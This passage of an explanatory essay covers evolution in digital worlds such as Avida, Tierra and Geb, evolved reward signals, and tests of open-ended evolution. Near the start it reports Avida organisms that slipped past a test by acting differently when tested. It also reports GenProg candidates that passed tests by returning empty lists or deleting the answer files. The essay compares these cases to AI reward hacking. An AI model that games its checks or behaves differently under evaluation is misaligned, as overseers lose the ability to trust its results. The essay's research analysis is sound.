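| No faster | Faster | Passes and spreads |

Ofria expected the test to leave only the first kind of mutant, but it also let through the fourth kind, the only kind with an advantage in the population. Even if such mutants were extremely rare, their descendants would take over. The pressure to replicate faster existed before the test, and the test removed the simple ways of doing so.

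The published account does not list the mutations involved, but one possible route takes only a few steps. Programs in Avida can jump or repeat instructions depending on the numbers they hold. Suppose a mutation makes copying depend on an input and stops it for the numbers used in the test. The organism rarely receives those numbers in the main population, so the mutation does little harm there. In the test, the mutant's replication rate is zero, which is no higher than its parent's, so it passes. Its descendants also have a rate of zero in the test, so if one of them later acquires a new task, it will pass too, however much faster it replicates in the population.

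The later behaviour could spread because Avida tested an organism only when a mutation had occurred, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed were never tested. If the same mutation occurred in five organisms, each with a 50 per cent chance of passing, there was a 97 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

To deceive Ofria on purpose, an organism would have needed some representation of the test and a preference for surviving it. A jump that depends on an input requires neither. If Ofria had removed the test, organisms with this mutation would still have stopped copying whenever they received those numbers. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues report that some programs in a soup of random code also behaved differently when tested.

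The collection contains simpler conflicts between a score and what its author wanted. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order, and an evolved version returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

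In the GenProg cases, the score did not match what the researchers wanted, and evolution maximised the score. Ofria's rule matched his aim well enough, since he wanted to exclude faster replicators and the test deleted those it detected. But his organisms reproduced by themselves, so selection for speed still acted on any that escaped the test. Writers on AI have since compared both kinds of case to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended.

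These stories are good evidence that such things can happen, because they come from the researchers who observed them. They can't show how often such things happen, because the organisers chose surprising cases and the account of Ofria's experiment doesn't give the number of runs or how much replication rates rose. Lehman and colleagues do think, though, that the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select.

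### Rewards that keep changing

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) changed the stated objective during Avida runs. The environment had two states and two sets of three tasks. In each state, tasks from one set multiplied merit by 2 and tasks from the other multiplied it by 0.8, and the sets swapped roles when the state changed. If the multipliers combine as in the 2003 experiment, an organism that performs all three rewarded tasks and none from the other set has its merit multiplied by 8 before a change and by about 0.5 after it.

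The researchers compared constant environments with ones that switched every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population and made every version that differed from it by one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They counted how many of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the opposite state.

In populations that had evolved in one constant environment, the median was a single mutant. The median was about 45,800, or roughly 1.5 per cent of all the mutants, in populations whose environment had switched every 30 generations. Lines of descent in these switching populations typically readapted within three updates of a switch, less than one generation. When the rewards instead changed at random among 64 possible combinations, the median was only 16, so continual change was not enough unless the same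 states came back.

Kumawat and colleagues write that the mutants available to these lineages "appeared to anticipate" the next change, because many versions suited to the opposite state already existed before the switch. The organisms could not predict it. A lineage that needed many mutations to readapt would lose ground to one that needed only one or two, and after hundreds of switches the surviving lineages had programs close to both solutions. In further experiments where mutation rates could also evolve, switching every 30 generations led to higher rates, which helped populations adapt to environments they had never encountered.

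The researchers had written rewards for logic tasks but none for the ability to switch between them. An organism gained no merit from having descendants that could readapt. The changing objective still gave adaptable lineages an advantage, which became visible only over many generations.

### What a stated objective adds

Avida's rewards work less directly than the scores in a genetic algorithm. They change how fast an organism runs, but the organism still has to copy itself. Kumawat and colleagues similarly say that the experimenter does not assign fitness in Avida and can only measure it as an outcome.

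Under the merit rule, an organism's reward can increase while its fitness falls. If a mutation lets an organism perform NAND but triples the number of steps it needs to reproduce, its merit doubles but its replication rate falls by a third. If the mutation breaks the copying code, the organism can perform all nine functions and still leave no offspring. In the 2003 experiment, 13 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU made copying less efficient, but the reward for EQU was large enough to outweigh the loss. If EQU had earned nothing, 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful overall.

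An objective written into the code can also have no effect on selection, because a reward influences which lineages spread only after some organism earns it. In the 50 populations where Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, no organism ever performed it, so those populations evolved as they would have with no rewards at all.

Cicala and colleagues tried to separate tasks from reproduction further than Avida does. In their system, solving a task makes a program more likely to interact with another program but does not speed up its copying. At first, implicit fitness favoured self-replicators that used all their space for copying and did nothing towards the stated objective, so the number of solved tasks fell. The number recovered only when more compact replicators appeared, with room for other code.

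In Avida, the experimenter can change the objective without changing the organisms, which helps to show that the objective lies in the reward settings rather than in the organisms. If Lenski and colleagues had stopped rewarding EQU at the end of a run, an organism that performed it would have gone on doing so, because nothing in its program registers the reward or compares EQU with another function. Its descendants would have kept the function until mutations destroyed it, because selection would no longer have removed the organisms that lost it. Avida experiments on learning and navigation come closer to giving organisms something to rank, but an organism that evolved EQU only responds to its inputs in a fixed way.

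## Simulated creatures that evolved their own reward signals

Unlike the Avida organisms that evolved EQU, a creature that learns has to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement, and its senses give it only indirect evidence. The review *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may turn this evidence into reinforcement signals, which strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. Pleasure and pain seem to work this way in animals.

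In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) call the mechanism that produces reward signals a motivation system and argue that at least part of it must be inborn. To learn which outcomes to favour, an animal would need an existing standard for judging them, and learning that standard would require another, without end. A motivation system is an internal objective because it ranks outcomes and steers behaviour by that ranking. Several researchers have tried to evolve one.

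### Two networks

David Ackley and Michael Littman, of the American telephone research company Bellcore, wanted to know whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) described their simulated world of plants, trees, walls, carnivores and creatures called agents. They published few of its settings and no code, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose many of the values themselves when they rebuilt it for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

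In the rebuilt world, agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. An agent can hold up to 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 units per move, so one that never eats starves after about 333 moves. Eating a plant restores its energy completely. A carnivore's attack removes a tenth of full health, and an agent dies when its health or energy reaches zero. An agent can hide from carnivores by climbing a tree. Reproducing requires at least 60 units of energy and uses 50.

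An agent sees up to four squares in each of four directions, and it also senses its own health and energy. Two simple neural networks process this information by multiplying each input by a number, called a weight, and adding up the results:

- **The action network** chooses which way to move. The agent inherits its starting weights, and learning changes them during the agent's life.
- **The evaluation network** gives the agent's situation a single score. The agent inherits these weights too, but they never change during its life.

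After each move, the agent compares the new score with the previous one. Learning makes the agent more likely to repeat the move in the same situation if the score rose, and less likely if it fell.

Suppose the evaluation network has a weight of 2 for plants to the north. In the rebuilt world, a plant produces an input of 0.67 from three squares away and 0.83 from two. When the agent moves one square north, from three squares away to two, this part of the score rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the agent learns to approach plants. With a weight of −2, the same move would lower the score, and the agent would learn to avoid plants.

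An agent that learns to approach plants tends to live longer and leave more offspring than one that learns to avoid them, which is likely to starve. Offspring inherit their parent's evaluation weights with occasional mutations. Selection can therefore shape the scores that agents assign, so the programmer doesn't have to specify that plants are good.

The score is an evolved proxy, an internal signal that spread because following it helped the agent's ancestors survive and reproduce. The evaluation network adds up inputs such as how close a plant is, without representing survival or counting offspring. Being close to plants usually helps agents in this world.

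Unlike the parasite in Tierra, these agents have an internal objective, because changing the sign of one evaluation weight would change what they learned to do. The objective is also partly intrinsic, since mutation and selection set the weights, although Ackley and Littman built the evaluation network and connected it to learning. The experiment shows how evolution can determine what an agent ranks higher or lower, but it leaves open how the ability to rank could arise, so it does not refute theorists who deny that evolution explains agency.

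### How long the populations survived

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with agents that only learned, agents that only evolved, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. Populations that combined learning and evolution were the most likely to survive to the end of the simulation, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. But Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper did not report how much results varied between runs.

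The rebuild ran each kind of population 4,000 times and recorded how long it took for every agent to die, up to a limit of 2,000 steps:

| Kind of agent | Average survival, in steps | Populations still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 2.3% |

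Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but it extended survival by only about 6 per cent over learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Selection needs many generations to work, and 2,000 steps may have been too few for it to offset the harm from mutations.

The comparison is also only indirect evidence that evolved evaluations help. Inheritance can improve the action network's starting weights as well as the evaluation network, and either improvement could explain the extra 61 steps. Selection had not improved the evaluations of agents that learned without inheritance, but these agents still outlasted agents with fixed weights, presumably because some happened to have useful evaluations and learned well from them.

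Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo then replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. With learning and evolution, average survival rose to 1,277 steps. How the agents represented their behaviour made more difference than adding evolution did.

### How inborn behaviour can protect bad evaluations

Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run for more than three million steps, far beyond the original time limit, and observed two effects that a 2,000-step trial would probably miss.

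The first was the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, in which behaviour that animals once had to learn gradually becomes inborn. Early agents had evaluation networks that favoured plants, and learned to approach them. Agents born with some tendency to approach plants wasted less time, so they left more offspring. Eventually, agents approached plants from birth. No agent passed on what it had learned, but learning kept agents alive while selection favoured those that had less to learn. Batali and Grundy found a similar shift from learned to inborn behaviour in some of their simulations.

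The second effect, called shielding, can follow from the first. Once a good action network is inborn, a bad evaluation network may do too little harm for selection to remove it. Suppose agents instinctively flee from carnivores. A mutation that gives a high score to being next to a carnivore would be disastrous for an agent that still had to learn what to do. But an agent that always flees is seldom close enough to a carnivore for the score to affect its learning, so the mutation can survive and spread by chance.

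Shielding is direct evidence that an evolved proxy can stop tracking survival. It also makes it harder to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. An observer who saw the agents flee from carnivores would conclude that they disliked them, even though the agents' evaluation networks might score carnivores highly. The agents would be fleeing because of inborn behaviour, and the high score would affect their actions only if learning had more opportunity to change that behaviour.

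The population eventually died out, but that alone doesn't show that its evaluations caused the extinction. A simulated population can also die out because of a food shortage or an unlucky run of deaths.

### Evaluations without a direct measure of health

These agents could evaluate a situation relatively easily because their evaluation networks received health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy tested whether a motivation system could evolve without such clear information.

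Each world has only 16 states and four possible actions. One works like a row of four switches, and each action flips a different switch. Having exactly two switches on adds 1 to an agent's fitness, having three or four on subtracts 1, and having none or one on adds nothing. The agent's networks receive the switch positions but no separate fitness signal. To evaluate states well, a population has to evolve weights that distinguish states with exactly two switches on from the rest.

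In some of these worlds, agents evolved motivation systems that evaluated the effects of actions quite accurately, and agents that could learn outperformed those whose behaviour was entirely inborn. This did not happen in other simulations, and the outcome depended on the details of the world and the agents' design.

The systems that worked also systematically rated some states as better or worse for fitness than they really were. These distortions often made the agents' behaviour more successful. Batali and Grundy explain that a distortion can make an important feature of the world easier to learn, or build a good strategy into the evaluation itself.

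### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formally defined this idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers usually write the reward function to match the task. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), they separated the reward function from the measure of success and asked which reward function would produce the most successful agent. They developed the framework further in 2010.

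Let F be the fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and R the reward function from which the agent learns. The agent A lives in an environment E, and h is the history of everything that happens to it there. The optimal reward function, R*, is then:

R* = the R that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the history of A learning from R in E

The average covers all the environments the agent might encounter. The designer, or evolution, selects for F, but the agent receives only R.

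If an agent could immediately work out the behaviour that maximised any reward, no R could beat F itself. An agent with limited time and a limited learning method may do better with a different reward. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) therefore treats the choice of R as the design of rewards for "bounded agents". R* depends on the agent as well as on the world, so two agents with different limitations could need different rewards to achieve the same F.

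In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Barriers divided the grid, so the agent had to pass through gaps in them. Eating relieved its hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The locations of food and water stayed the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps but varied between lives.

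The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the most successful:

| State | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry and not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry and not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Fitness is the same in the first two rows, but the best reward function gives the agent 0.04 less reward when it is thirsty. This penalty gives the agent an immediate reason to drink. An agent that learned only from fitness would have to discover that drinking helps later, after it has travelled to the food and eaten. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst.

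Performance was highest with a penalty of 0.04 and fell when the penalty was much larger or smaller. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that the agent spent too little time eating. For example, a large positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage an agent to stay beside the water, where its fitness would never rise.

Some proxy rewards in the experiment therefore fail. An agent rewarded too strongly for avoiding thirst pursues that reward at the expense of fitness, although a milder version of the same reward helps. But Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every combination on a list, without simulating a population that inherited them. Their search rejected the failed rewards, and selection for fitness would tend to remove them too.

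In a second experiment, an agent had to open a closed box to get food and eat it on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 in most other situations. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared, the agent could exploit it at once, whereas an agent rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

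Someone who watched only the first half of that life might think the agent was playing or curious about boxes. Its reward for opening them was as basic as its reward for eating, and it had both rewards because they led to greater fitness over its whole life. If the food had never appeared, the agent would have kept opening boxes for the reward alone. This follows from how the agent learns, but the experiment did not test it.

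### Memory and learning in Avida

Avida does not give organisms a separate network for evaluating situations. To find out whether learning could evolve anyway, researchers took an ancestor that did not move and could not learn, and placed it in environments with trails of nutrients. The nutrients carried cues about which way the trail went, but the code to read and use those cues had to evolve. Each organism was given a randomly chosen trail before it reproduced, and success at following the trail raised its share of processor time under Avida's merit rule.

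Behaviour evolved in a predictable order, with simpler abilities serving as parts of more complex ones. An organism might first evolve to move forward, then to stop when it left the trail, and then to turn when it read a particular cue. The organism appears to aim to stay on the trail, but its program only links cues to movements and doesn't need to rank outcomes to follow a rule such as "if the cue is 1, turn left".

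In other Avida experiments, some cues meant "repeat the last turn", so an organism had to remember that turn to respond correctly. Organisms evolved this memory, but it stored information about the past and did not rank possible futures as better or worse.

Associative learning comes closer to an evolved reward signal. If cue 1 means "left" in one lifetime and "right" in the next, no inherited rule for it can always be correct, but an organism could try a turn, check whether it was still on the trail, and store the result. The researchers reported that organisms evolved to learn this way where cues varied between generations but stayed consistent within a lifetime. They also described an intrinsic value system that evolved with the behaviour and reinforced what the organisms learned.

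This value system may be the best candidate for an intrinsic objective in Avida, because nobody built a place for one into the organisms. The check for being on the trail sorts outcomes into good and bad, and reversing it would make the organism learn the wrong turns. But the whole process could be a short fixed procedure with one stored fact, in which "good" means only "store this turn and continue". The organism has a standard for correcting its turns, which is far less than a general aim that it could pursue by new means, such as finding nutrients without a trail.

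A fixed rule can produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an aim. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played video games without a reward signal. A network had a chance of being copied at each step it survived, and it died when it met a condition that the researchers had set. *Space Invaders* ended when the player destroyed the last alien, so networks evolved that left one alien alive and dodged its shots. Selection for long life explains why these networks appeared to value survival above victory, even if nothing inside them ranked the two.

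### Rewards that change from parent to offspring

An evaluation network that stays fixed for life can improve only through selection. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried a faster method. His creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated three-dimensional world where they can eat plants and one another, process inedible fruit into food, and exchange goods and signals. They learn collectively from a reward function with several components, each with a coefficient that sets how much a particular kind of event is worth.

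An Ent inherits from its mother a coefficient for each reward component and an expectation of how much reward that component will bring over time. It adjusts both numbers based on its own experience before passing them on to its offspring. Bailey calls this Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE). Unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, which inherited only what mutation and selection had produced, an Ent can inherit the results of its mother's experience.

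Bailey gave the population challenges that threatened its survival. The Ents abandoned a behaviour that had been rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, came to do more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items in their world. Nobody intervened to change the rewards during the run, and no reward depended on the population's size or survival.

The reward behind the harmful behaviour clearly conflicted with survival, but the Ents had it from the start, so it wasn't a proxy that had evolved under earlier conditions and then failed. Bailey also designed the updating procedure used to correct it. His experiment shows that a population can revise its rewards without a fixed measure of success, but not that natural selection would produce a procedure for doing so.

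### When the world changes

None of these experiments evolved a reward in one world and then moved the creatures to another where it misled them, so the prediction that a proxy would fail there is an inference from how the agents work. If plants became poisonous in Ackley and Littman's world, an agent whose evaluation network favoured plants would still rate its situation more highly as it approached one. Learning would strengthen the fatal behaviour, and the agent could not revise its evaluation weights.

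However, the outcome would depend on the other weights. The evaluation network also receives the agent's health, so a sharp fall in health after eating could lower the score and discourage the agent from eating another plant. This direct health signal, which made the original task easier, would therefore also give some protection if the world changed. Batali and Grundy's agents had no such signal, so they would probably be more vulnerable. Writers on AI have discussed a similar risk, called mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with its own objective.

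Recent work has mostly focused on which internal rewards a designer should choose. The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares rewards that an agent can calculate entirely from what it observes. One is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. On an open grid where four moves lead reliably to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits, because identifying one of four outcomes takes two yes-or-no answers. If the agent's actions could lead to only two outcomes, empowerment would be at most 1 bit.

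An agent rewarded for empowerment may avoid dead ends and seek places that leave it many options, which often helps it survive. But it can also stay indefinitely in a small area with many reachable squares. In that case the reward is a poor guide to exploration, because the agent is doing what the formula favours.

Belikov calls these rewards intrinsic because the agent calculates them from its own observations. The researcher still writes the formula, so the rewards are explicit objectives built into the agent. Belikov argues that evolution must have given organisms some intrinsic preferences, and asks whether such rewards could support increasingly complex behaviour in artificial networks without a shared external objective.

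He proposes three experiments. The first would limit resources so that an agent could not settle permanently into a single rewarding routine. The second would connect many agents, each with its own internal reward, to see whether they specialised and organised themselves. The third would let an agent develop general movement skills before it pursued particular goals. The first experiment is closest to the conditions in which Ackley and Littman's evaluations evolved, because an agent that followed an unhelpful reward would run out of energy.

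## Did evolution in these worlds stay open-ended?

Ray expected each new way of life in Tierra to give other organisms something new to adapt to. If that process never ends, a digital world can keep producing new ways to succeed, and might eventually produce organisms with new aims. Otherwise, its organisms eventually only refine or repeat what they already do.

Evolution in Tierra does not seem to have stayed open-ended. Taylor writes in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that the system produced complex and diverse organisms at first, but that after a while observers saw no further significant innovations. Other digital worlds repeated this result, and he says it gave rise to research on open-ended evolution. Because Tierra's programs never stopped mutating and "significant" is an observer's judgement, researchers needed a way to tell new adaptations from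 mere change.

### Measuring innovation by how long it lasts

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, started from the idea that a useful innovation tends to persist. The researcher first chooses what to count as a component, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program) or a family of animals. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Four quantities follow:

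- **Activity of a component:** the value of its counter, or zero once it is extinct.
- **Diversity:** the number of components present.
- **Mean activity:** the sum of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- **New activity:** the sum of the counters that fall within a chosen band, divided by the diversity. The band lies just above the level that a component could easily reach by luck.

To measure how much persistence luck alone can produce, the researchers run a second simulation, called a neutral shadow, alongside the real one. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and whenever an organism dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. Shadow creatures have genotypes but no behaviour, so they can persist only by luck.

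Suppose a run contains three genotypes. A exists throughout, B appears at step 2 and is gone by step 3, and C appears at step 3 and survives. In the shadow, a new genotype appears at each of the first three steps, and each lasts exactly two steps.

| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Mean activity | Mean activity in the shadow |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
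| 3 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting the shadow's mean leaves 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, so selection seems to be preserving something by the end. No shadow genotype's activity exceeds 2, so 3 is the lowest activity that counts as evidence of adaptation. If the band contains only the value 3, new activity is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 at step 3, when A reaches that level, and zero at every other step. At step 4, A's activity is already above the band and C's is still below it. With real data, Bedau and colleagues centred the band on the activity value that was equally likely to have come from the real run or the shadow.

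They then sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

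A measure such as diversity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would rise from 1,000 after a million steps to 10,000 after a hundred million.

In Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland, agents are strings of letters that fight, trade and exchange genetic material. An agent reproduces once it has collected enough letters to copy its string. Echo has no formula for scoring agents. When the mutation rate was extremely low or extremely high, Echo behaved just like its shadow. Under better conditions it kept producing adaptations, but its diversity always levelled off, so it never reached class 3.

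One set of fossil data covered 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and another covered 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity grew in both over roughly the last 570 million years, despite mass extinctions. Bedau and colleagues could not run a shadow of the Earth, so they assumed that any family that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted. They also acknowledged that diversity could appear to grow because more fossils are available from recent periods. The biosphere therefore passed an easier version of the test than the one Echo failed.

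The criterion of interest in this test is persistence. Births and deaths in each world determine what persists, but the researcher decides which components to count. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would reach class 3, and they called building a class 3 system one of the field's highest priorities.

### Complexity in Tierra

Persistence does not show whether organisms become more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms directly. Length is a poor guide to complexity because a program can contain instructions that have no effect, so his measure accounts for how many different programs behave the same way. Tierra has 32 instructions, which gives 32^80 possible programs of length 80. If 32^30 of them behave like a particular organism, that organism's complexity is 80 − 30 = 50 instructions,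 because the other 30 instructions' worth of length carries no information about its behavior.

Standish applied this measure of complexity, the amount of code that affects behaviour, to a run in which Tierra's scheduler favoured neither small nor large organisms. The organisms grew longer, but their complexity did not increase. The sudden growth that Ray saw under neutral settings therefore need not mean that his organisms were doing anything more elaborate. Standish had to decide what counted as the same behaviour, and one run can't rule out growth in complexity under other settings.

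### Geb and the case for unbounded evolution

The first claims to have reached class 3 came soon after the test. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models and said the last one showed unbounded activity. He found their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measured. The computer scientist Alastair Channon disputed that the models had passed, because one produced less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only during their initial growth.

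Channon's own system, Geb, is a stronger candidate. He describes it in full in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to inherited rules and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The network can make the agent reproduce with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn either way or move forward. Geb has no fitness function and no food, so everything that affects an agent's success comes from what other agents do.

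In every run Channon had done, agents of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce. Signals from each agent's network kept its neighbours spinning too, which made them hard to attack. Other agents then evolved to pick up these signals, turn to face the spinning agents and hold that direction while attacking. More species seemed to follow, but Channon could not work out how most of their networks operated.

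He therefore turned to the activity statistics, using the inherited growth rules that agents used as his components. Limits on population and network size capped the number of these rules, but mean activity could still grow indefinitely. Bedau and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in a footnote but had not observed it. In a run of six million steps and more than 580 million reproductions, mean activity kept rising well above the shadow's, and new activity stayed positive. Channon called this class 3b and described Geb as the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test.

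He then found two weaknesses in the test. The shadow population starts out identical to the real one but drifts away from it, so after millions of steps it no longer shows how the current agents would fare by luck alone. Mean activity can also rise without limit when nothing much is happening. If one of ten components lasts forever while the others keep replacing one another, the mean rises by 0.1 every step.

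Channon's revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A growth rule gains a point if it survives to the next reset in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse happens. A rule that survives in both gets no points, because luck would have been enough to preserve it. He also replaced the mean with the median, which a single long-lived rule cannot push up. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In three others the population almost died out, and in two the only species left stopped reproducing. Channon attributed both kinds of failure to the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time.

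The median does not remove the problem completely. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that the median also rises without limit if selection preserves slightly more than half the components unchanged forever, such as six out of ten, whatever the others do. Selection that keeps an old trait in place looks the same in these statistics as selection that builds on it. They also object to the common practice of judging by eye whether a graph is levelling off, and recommend fitting mathematical models to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit.

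Geb is good evidence that adaptive growth rules can keep accumulating for millions of steps without a stated objective, but much weaker evidence that new aims kept appearing. Channon himself writes that new behaviours in Geb become impossible in practice to understand or even identify, so nobody can say what its later agents did that earlier ones did not.

### Several kinds of open-endedness

In July 2015, researchers met in York to compare definitions of open-ended evolution. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* that the participants disagreed about its essential ingredient. Guillaume Beslon argued for major transitions, in which separate individuals combine into a larger one, as cells did in the first animals. He doubted that even biology could keep producing them, because each new level contains fewer individuals, which makes it harder for beneficial mutations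 to spread. David Ackley added that in a finite world, such transitions would eventually leave a single individual that lived forever. He also objected to activity statistics, because a researcher who decides in advance to count cells will miss when the cells combine into an animal.

The workshop concluded that there was more than one interesting kind of open-ended evolution. Packard, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution and Open-Endedness*, list the kinds that came out of it. Four involve the continuing production of adaptive novelty:

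- new adaptations
- new kinds of entities
- major transitions and new levels of organisation
- improvements in the ability to evolve.

The other two kinds are continuing growth in the complexity of individuals and of their interactions. A system can have one kind without the others. For example, Avida's organisms became better at readapting when rewards switched back and forth, but that didn't require them to form larger individuals.

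Dolson and colleagues turned this more modest view into a set of measurements called MODES. They think of open-endedness as a matter of degree, so their aim is to compare systems and settings without declaring any of them open-ended. MODES first discards components whose lineages die out within a chosen number of generations. Where possible, it also reduces each genome to the instructions that fitness depends on, using the kind of replacement test that Lenski and colleagues applied to EQU. It then measures four things:

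- **Change** is the number of surviving components that were not among the survivors at the previous check.
- **Novelty** is the number that have never been among the survivors before.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of meaningful instructions in any surviving component.
- **Ecology** is the diversity of the surviving components, measured in bits. It is higher when there are more kinds and when they are equally common. Two equally common kinds give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

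Suppose the survivors at one check are P and Q, and at the next they are Q, R and S. Change is 2, because R and S were not among the previous survivors. If S had also survived at some earlier check, novelty is only 1. A population that cycles among the same few forms can therefore have a lot of change and no novelty. Dolson and colleagues saw something like this when they evolved 20-bit strings on a fixed fitness landscape and penalised strings that were too similar to one another. The penalty increased change and diversity but not final novelty, presumably because the population kept returning to strings it had already found.

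They also ran Avida 30 times in each of several conditions. When organisms gained only by copying themselves, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as shorter, more efficient programs took over. When Avida rewarded the nine logic functions, including the stepping stones to EQU, complexity was still rising at the end, but novelty slowly declined and diversity stayed low. The continuing growth in complexity depended on tasks that the experimenters had written.

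The criterion can also be much looser than a list of tasks. In Chromaria, a world that Lisa Soros studied with an early version of these measures, the creatures are coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a region that matches their colours. When they settle there, their colours become part of the environment and create new places for others to match, so the creatures determine which colours meet the requirement Soros wrote. Dolson and colleagues report that she found change and novelty depended on this feedback, on a minimum requirement, and on the creatures choosing for themselves how to interact with the world.

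### Novelty that nobody finds interesting

For any given measure of open-endedness, someone can usually build a dull system that scores well on it. Channon gave the example at York of a system in which bit strings can grow and longer ones always have an advantage. Evolution there will produce new adaptations forever, but all of them will be longer strings.

Arend Hintze (2019) built a working example, which Taylor describes in his reply to it. Each agent's genome is a list of the moves left, right and forward, which the agent follows across a grid. It earns points for each square it crosses, but fewer if many other agents cross that square, so unusual paths score higher. The genomes became steadily more complex, as measured by how little a standard program could compress them, and separate runs grew increasingly different. Hintze claimed that his model met all the published requirements for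 open-ended evolution, although the agents did nothing but move around the grid. He concluded that researchers should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake and find better definitions of complexity and diversity.

Taylor disagreed, and disputed that the model met his requirements. He distinguishes exploring a space of possibilities from discovering something that opens up a larger space. Hintze's agents can only explore, because each symbol in the genome has a fixed meaning and the world has no physics through which a sequence of moves could come to do anything new. The best path depends on what other agents do, but the rule that rewards unusual paths is fixed, and the agents can't change it. By this standard, evolving more kinds of path does not give the agents a new kind of aim.

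Another reply is that some measures are harder to game than this suggests. Channon cites experiments in which Stout and Spector tried and failed to get simple, unlifelike systems into class 3 under his revised version of the test. Simple fitness functions gave either a steady supply of innovations or innovations that lasted, but not both. This is evidence that the test resists the particular tricks they tried, but it doesn't answer Dolson's objection, which concerns systems that do preserve their components.

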